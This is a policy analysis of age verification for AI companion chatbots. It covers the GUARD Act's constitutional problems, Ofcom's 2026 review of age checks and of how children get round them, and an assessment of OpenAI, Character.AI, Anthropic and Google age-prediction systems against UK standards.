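The GUARD Act faces a difficulty because the reasoning in *Paxton* starts from a kind of speech that states may deny to minors, and most of what a companion chatbot writes is not obscene for anyone. A 16-year-old might talk to a fictional detective or tell a chatbot about a bad day at school. The Congressional Research Service notes that, outside that category of speech, some courts have applied strict scrutiny to restrictions on minors' access to online platforms and struck them down. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi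 enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

ITIF makes this free-speech argument against the GUARD Act and also argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The bill has no exception for parental permission. The CHATBOT Act involves parents more directly, but Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues that it would impose one set of rules on how every family manages a teenager's use of AI.

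Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that the law restricts a product designed to create attachment, whatever opinions it expresses. Courts have found that some limits on the design of online platforms do not restrict speech, according to the Congressional Research Service, and such limits are much easier to defend. Courts have also not settled how far chatbot output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

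The bill's definition makes that defence harder, because whether a chatbot is a companion depends partly on what it expresses, such as affection or a claim to be a fictional character. A court could treat that as a content-based distinction. The drafters seem to have expected this problem, since one of the findings calls protecting children from companions "a compelling governmental interest", a term from the strict scrutiny test. The committee also excluded general chatbots from the age checks, which makes the law easier to defend as carefully limited.

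The UK's planned limit would probably be easier to defend in a US court than the GUARD Act's ban. An age check that unlocks only sexual features is close to what the Supreme Court approved in *Paxton*, if the law defines those features by the US test for material that is obscene to minors. Such a check would still let 16-year-olds talk to an AI companion, which is the part of the product that most worries the GUARD Act's supporters.

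## Do the checks work, and would AI companies' age prediction pass?

British age checks have kept many children out of the pornography sites that use them properly, but children can still find sites that have no checks. Age inference, which AI companies call age prediction, has a weaker record. Ofcom has told social media companies to replace it or prove it works, and AI companies' descriptions of their systems omit most of the evidence Ofcom would want.

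### The first six months

The Online Safety Act required Ofcom to review how well age assurance was working. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), published on 15 July, draws on data that the regulator used its legal powers to demand from 32 services: 19 pornography sites, nine social media services and four dating services. It also uses surveys, traffic estimates and a study that tracked children's devices.

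The 32 services are not a representative sample. Most of the evidence comes from July to December 2025, so the review misses many later changes. Ofcom calls the findings early and says its research cannot show that the checks caused any change in what children saw.

The 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks in those six months, up from 3 million in the previous six. The increase shows how quickly the checks spread, but the total includes any checks that children passed by mistake.

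The share of children who recalled seeing harmful content hardly changed. In spring 2025, before the duties began, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind in the previous four weeks, and at the end of the year 73% did. About 1,400 children answered the first survey and 1,600 the second, so the rise could be due to chance, but a large fall would have shown up.

The survey is an imperfect test of age checks. It also covered bullying and hateful content, for which the Act does not require age checks, and a platform that has correctly identified a user as 13 can still show her harmful posts if its moderation is poor. One encouraging result was that the share of children who had seen something inappropriate that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%.

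The tracking study gives better evidence on pornography because it did not rely on memory. Ofcom followed 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, using software on their phones, tablets and computers. Of these children, 8% opened a pornography site, and half of that group visited only sites with age checks. About 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met a check.

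These details come from a small group, since 8% of the panel is only about 56 children. Five children had also visited pornography sites in an earlier phase of the study. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight. But one 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the first phase visited 25 different sites in the second.

### Where the visitors went

Ofcom concluded that age checks work at individual pornography sites that follow its guidance, but not yet across the sector. By June 2026, 64 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites had checks, ten blocked British visitors, and 26 did neither.

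To see where visitors had gone, Ofcom compared estimated traffic to 58 sites between April 2025 and January 2026. Traffic fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable overall at the 17 without them, though ten of those 17 grew, one from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to around 25,000.

Most of the lost visitors do not seem to have moved to sites without checks. Across a much larger group of about 21,000 adult sites, daily visits fell by roughly a third. Some people probably watched less, and others used VPNs, which the traffic estimates only partly capture.

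A determined child, though, needs to find only one site without protections. In the tracking study, 62% of the children who visited pornography sites had gone to one directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms, 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing led to sites without protections. Ofcom warns against comparing the two figures because its methods differed. Google and Microsoft have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

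Dating apps show that a check can also fail at a single service. All four dating services in the review used facial age estimation. Yet in December 2025, about 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as before the duties began. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers. Several of the services had no challenge age, and two had no liveness detection, so a photograph of an adult might have passed. The services have since begun to fix both problems.

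### How children get round the checks

Survey figures for circumvention differ widely, mainly because the surveys cover different kinds of check. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a study for the government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Ofcom's surveys were narrower, covering strong checks and VPNs.

| Survey | What children said they had done | Share |
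|---|---|---|
| BMG Research | Got round any age check, including a tick box | 39% |
| BMG Research | Got round a check by changing their apparent location | 10% |
| Ofcom | Got round a highly effective check in the past year | 5% |
| Ofcom | Used a VPN in the past six months for content or features meant for older people | 5% |

The 39% figure is a poor guide to how well face scans or identity checks work, because the most common way children pretended to be older was by entering a false birth date, and the British standard already rules out relying on self-declared birth dates. Among children who had pretended to be old enough, 11% had used a parent's or relative's ID, and 6% had used altered images or disguises. Ofcom acknowledges that the 5% figures may be too low, because children may not want to admit such things to a researcher.

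Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, found that only 7% of children who had bypassed age checks had used a VPN to do it, although VPNs get much of the public attention. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK have risen from 1.2 million to 2.2 million since the duties began, but Ofcom cannot tell how many of the new users are children. Internet Matters also told Ofcom that some parents were helping children bypass the checks.

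Avoiding a check may be more common than defeating one. In the BMG survey, 53% of children said they had chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check, and 37% had chosen one because it had no check.

### The cost to privacy

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a security breach involving 5CA, a customer-service contractor. The breach may have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review users' appeals against decisions about their age.

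The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom about a breach that matches this description, although Ofcom does not name the company in its account. The association said the system was not designed for sensitive data, and that collecting less data and being more open about it would have reduced the damage. In Biometric Update's *UK aims to lead the world with new age restrictions*, Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, calls for a clear distinction between checking someone's age and checking their identity.

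Several pornography sites told Ofcom that their suppliers send them only a pass or a fail, and two social media services said they process the data on the user's own device. Appeals are a harder privacy problem, because an age estimate will sometimes be wrong and an adult who wants to correct it may still have to send a passport photo. Age prediction has the same problem, since it also mistakes some adults for minors.

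### Why Ofcom left out age inference

Four social media services in Ofcom's review used age inference. Users first state their age, and a model then checks it against their activity and account information and keeps updating its estimate. If the estimate is uncertain, or a user behaves unlike someone of the stated age, the service may ask for a face scan, an identity document or other proof of age.

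Most of these companies defended the approach on privacy grounds. They said that asking everyone for an official document would mean collecting a lot of personal data from young users.

The main difficulty is that a model has to observe someone before it can estimate their age, and a child may come across harmful material during that time. In January 2025 Ofcom therefore ruled out age inference for services devoted to harmful content, such as pornography sites. It accepted that inference might in theory help on services that admit children, but in April 2025 it left the method off the list for those services too, because it lacked evidence that inference worked. A company that wants to rely on inference should show how accurately its model detects children, how long detection takes and how the company protects children in the meantime.

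Ofcom expects a platform using inference to treat every user as a child until it determines they are an adult, even if they say they are over 18. This largely solves the timing problem, but it means adults start with a restricted service.

The Information Commissioner's Office sees a smaller role for inference. It accepts inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a strong age gate, if the company can show that this is effective, necessary and proportionate, but not as a replacement for the gate.

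Neither regulator objects to every use of account history. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that platforms may infer some adults' ages from past activity when the under-16 ban begins. One social media service in Ofcom's review already checks whether an account was created before 2012. Anyone who was 13 then is an adult now, so this is much safer than guessing from the videos someone watches.

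### Comparing four platforms' counts

Ofcom had no direct way to test the four companies' models, so it asked each company how many users received its protections for children and compared that figure with its own estimate of how many children used the service, which drew on several sources. Some companies' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates, so those companies may have missed a significant proportion of their child users.

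Part of the gap may arise because Ofcom's estimates included people who used a service without logging in, while the companies generally counted accounts. Two of the four companies said they keep sensitive or harmful content from logged-out users, so children in that group might be protected without appearing in the companies' figures. Ofcom was still concerned about the large and consistent gaps, but it did not publish the numbers, so outsiders can't judge how large they were.

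Even matching totals would not have proved that a model worked, because a platform could miss 100,000 children, wrongly label 100,000 adults as children, and still report the right number of children.

Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok on the day it published the review. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) told companies relying on inference to switch to a listed method "without delay" or give Ofcom compelling evidence that their own method was highly effective. It also said that current inference methods could not enforce a minimum age. Biometric Update's *Ofcom seeks clarity resources on social media age regulation* reports that in June Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's online safety group director, wrote that evidence from Australia's under-16 ban did not yet show that these methods were effective and protected privacy.

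### OpenAI's age prediction

AI companies face the same problems. The company statements described here date from mid-2025 to January 2026, and the companies may have changed their systems since.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. Its model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day the user is active, how they use the service over time and the age they have given. If it predicts that someone is under 18, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI says it defaults to the under-18 version when it lacks confidence or information about a user's age. An adult wrongly given that version can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an identity-checking company.

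The default is close to what Ofcom asks of social media platforms, but its value depends on the confidence threshold for treating someone as an adult. A hypothetical service might have 9 million adult users and 1 million children. If a high threshold missed 5% of the children and wrongly restricted 10% of the adults, 50,000 children would get the adult version and 900,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept the limits. A lower threshold would wrongly restrict fewer adults but give more children the adult version.

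The selfie check corrects only the error of giving an adult the teenage version, because that adult has a reason to complain. A 15-year-old who gets the adult version will probably never see the check.

OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates, so it would not meet Ofcom's technical accuracy criterion, which requires test results. The system's robustness is also doubtful, because a teenager could use a parent's old account, which would have an adult's history. For reliability, OpenAI would need to show that its predictions stay steady when someone's routine changes, for example during the school holidays. For fairness, it would need to check whether the model mistakes some groups of adults, such as those returning to education, for children more often than others.

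Age prediction alone would therefore probably fail as the check that unlocks sexual features under the UK's planned rules. OpenAI's fallback, photo-ID matching or facial age estimation, is more likely to pass because Ofcom accepts both methods, provided that OpenAI uses liveness detection and a suitable challenge age. Prediction makes more sense for deciding which users should get compulsory breaks, because a mistake would only briefly interrupt an adult.

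### Character.AI, Anthropic and Google

Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters, set itself a harder task in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company said it would enforce the rule with its own age model and outside services, including Persona.

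Age inference is weakest at enforcing a complete ban on a feature. If a new user claims to be 20 and can start chatting at once, the model can only infer their age after the conversation has begun. To meet Ofcom's standard, Character.AI would have to block open-ended chat until it had determined that the user was an adult, preferably with a method on Ofcom's list. Its announcement did not promise this and gave no error rates.

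Anthropic requires users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18 and asks them to confirm this when they sign up. This is self-declaration, so it fails Ofcom's test. Anthropic also uses software to flag conversations in which a user says they are a minor, but this catches mainly children who are honest about their age. In December 2025 it said it was developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user is under 18. Ofcom points out, however, that the Act does not require companies to use highly effective checks to enforce a minimum age they have chosen themselves, so falling short of that standard does not by itself break the law.

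Google lets teenagers use its Gemini chatbot. In 2025 it began using a model in the United States to estimate the ages of people with Google accounts from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. Adults can correct a mistake with a selfie or identity document. A long-standing Google account gives the model far more evidence than a new account or a few chats would, but using that history also raises larger privacy questions. Google would still need to publish results for British users to show that its estimates met the standard.

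### What may not carry over to chatbots

The social media findings are a reason to doubt AI companies' age predictions, but they don't show how accurate those predictions are, because the two rely on different evidence. Social media companies can use a person's friends and viewing history, while AI companies usually have no network of friends to draw on but can use what the person writes. If a child mentions their Year 9 teacher in their first message, that is better evidence of their age than a month of viewing history might be.

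Those words can also mislead. A parent may paste in a child's homework, a teacher may ask for help with a lesson for 12-year-olds, and a novelist may write in a teenager's voice. Some teenagers ask for help with code and reveal nothing about their age.

A social media platform can hide a harmful post until it has established that the viewer is an adult. But a chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so knowing a user's age helps only if the under-18 version behaves more safely. If the worry is that children will become dependent on a companion chatbot, an age-prediction model that takes weeks to identify a child may do so after the attachment has formed.

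Ofcom could repeat its comparison of totals for chatbots, since it already surveys children's use of them. It would need to separate people with accounts from those without, because some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, have let people chat without logging in. Researchers could also use test accounts, which the social media comparison lacked. They could open these accounts with false adult birth dates, write as teenagers of different ages and measure how long each chatbot took to respond to signs that the user was a teenager.

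### Moving to other chatbots

Children who meet an age check on one chatbot could look for one that doesn't check, as some did with pornography sites. The closest parallel to an unchecked pornography site is a small companion site run from abroad with no age check. A child could find one through a search engine without any technical skill.

A capable teenager with a good computer could avoid OpenAI's or Google's age prediction by running a model at home, though this takes more effort. Some developers publish models that people can download and run on their own computers, with no account and no company watching the conversation. The UK's new powers over chatbots apply to internet services, so they probably would not cover a model that runs entirely on a laptop, although they could cover a website that offers the same model.

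How many children move to other services will depend partly on what they lose by staying. A pornography site with an age check offers a child nothing, while ChatGPT's under-18 version still helps with homework and answers most questions. Few children would install their own model to avoid a break reminder. A teenager who has lost a favourite companion has a stronger reason to leave, so a complete ban like Character.AI's is likely to push more users elsewhere than a safer version would.

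Checks on phones or in app stores could close some of these routes. Ofcom expects more from both and is due to report on app stores by January 2027. An app-store check could cover a companion app from a small foreign company, and even an app that runs a model on the phone itself. It would not cover a website opened in a browser or a model downloaded to a home computer.
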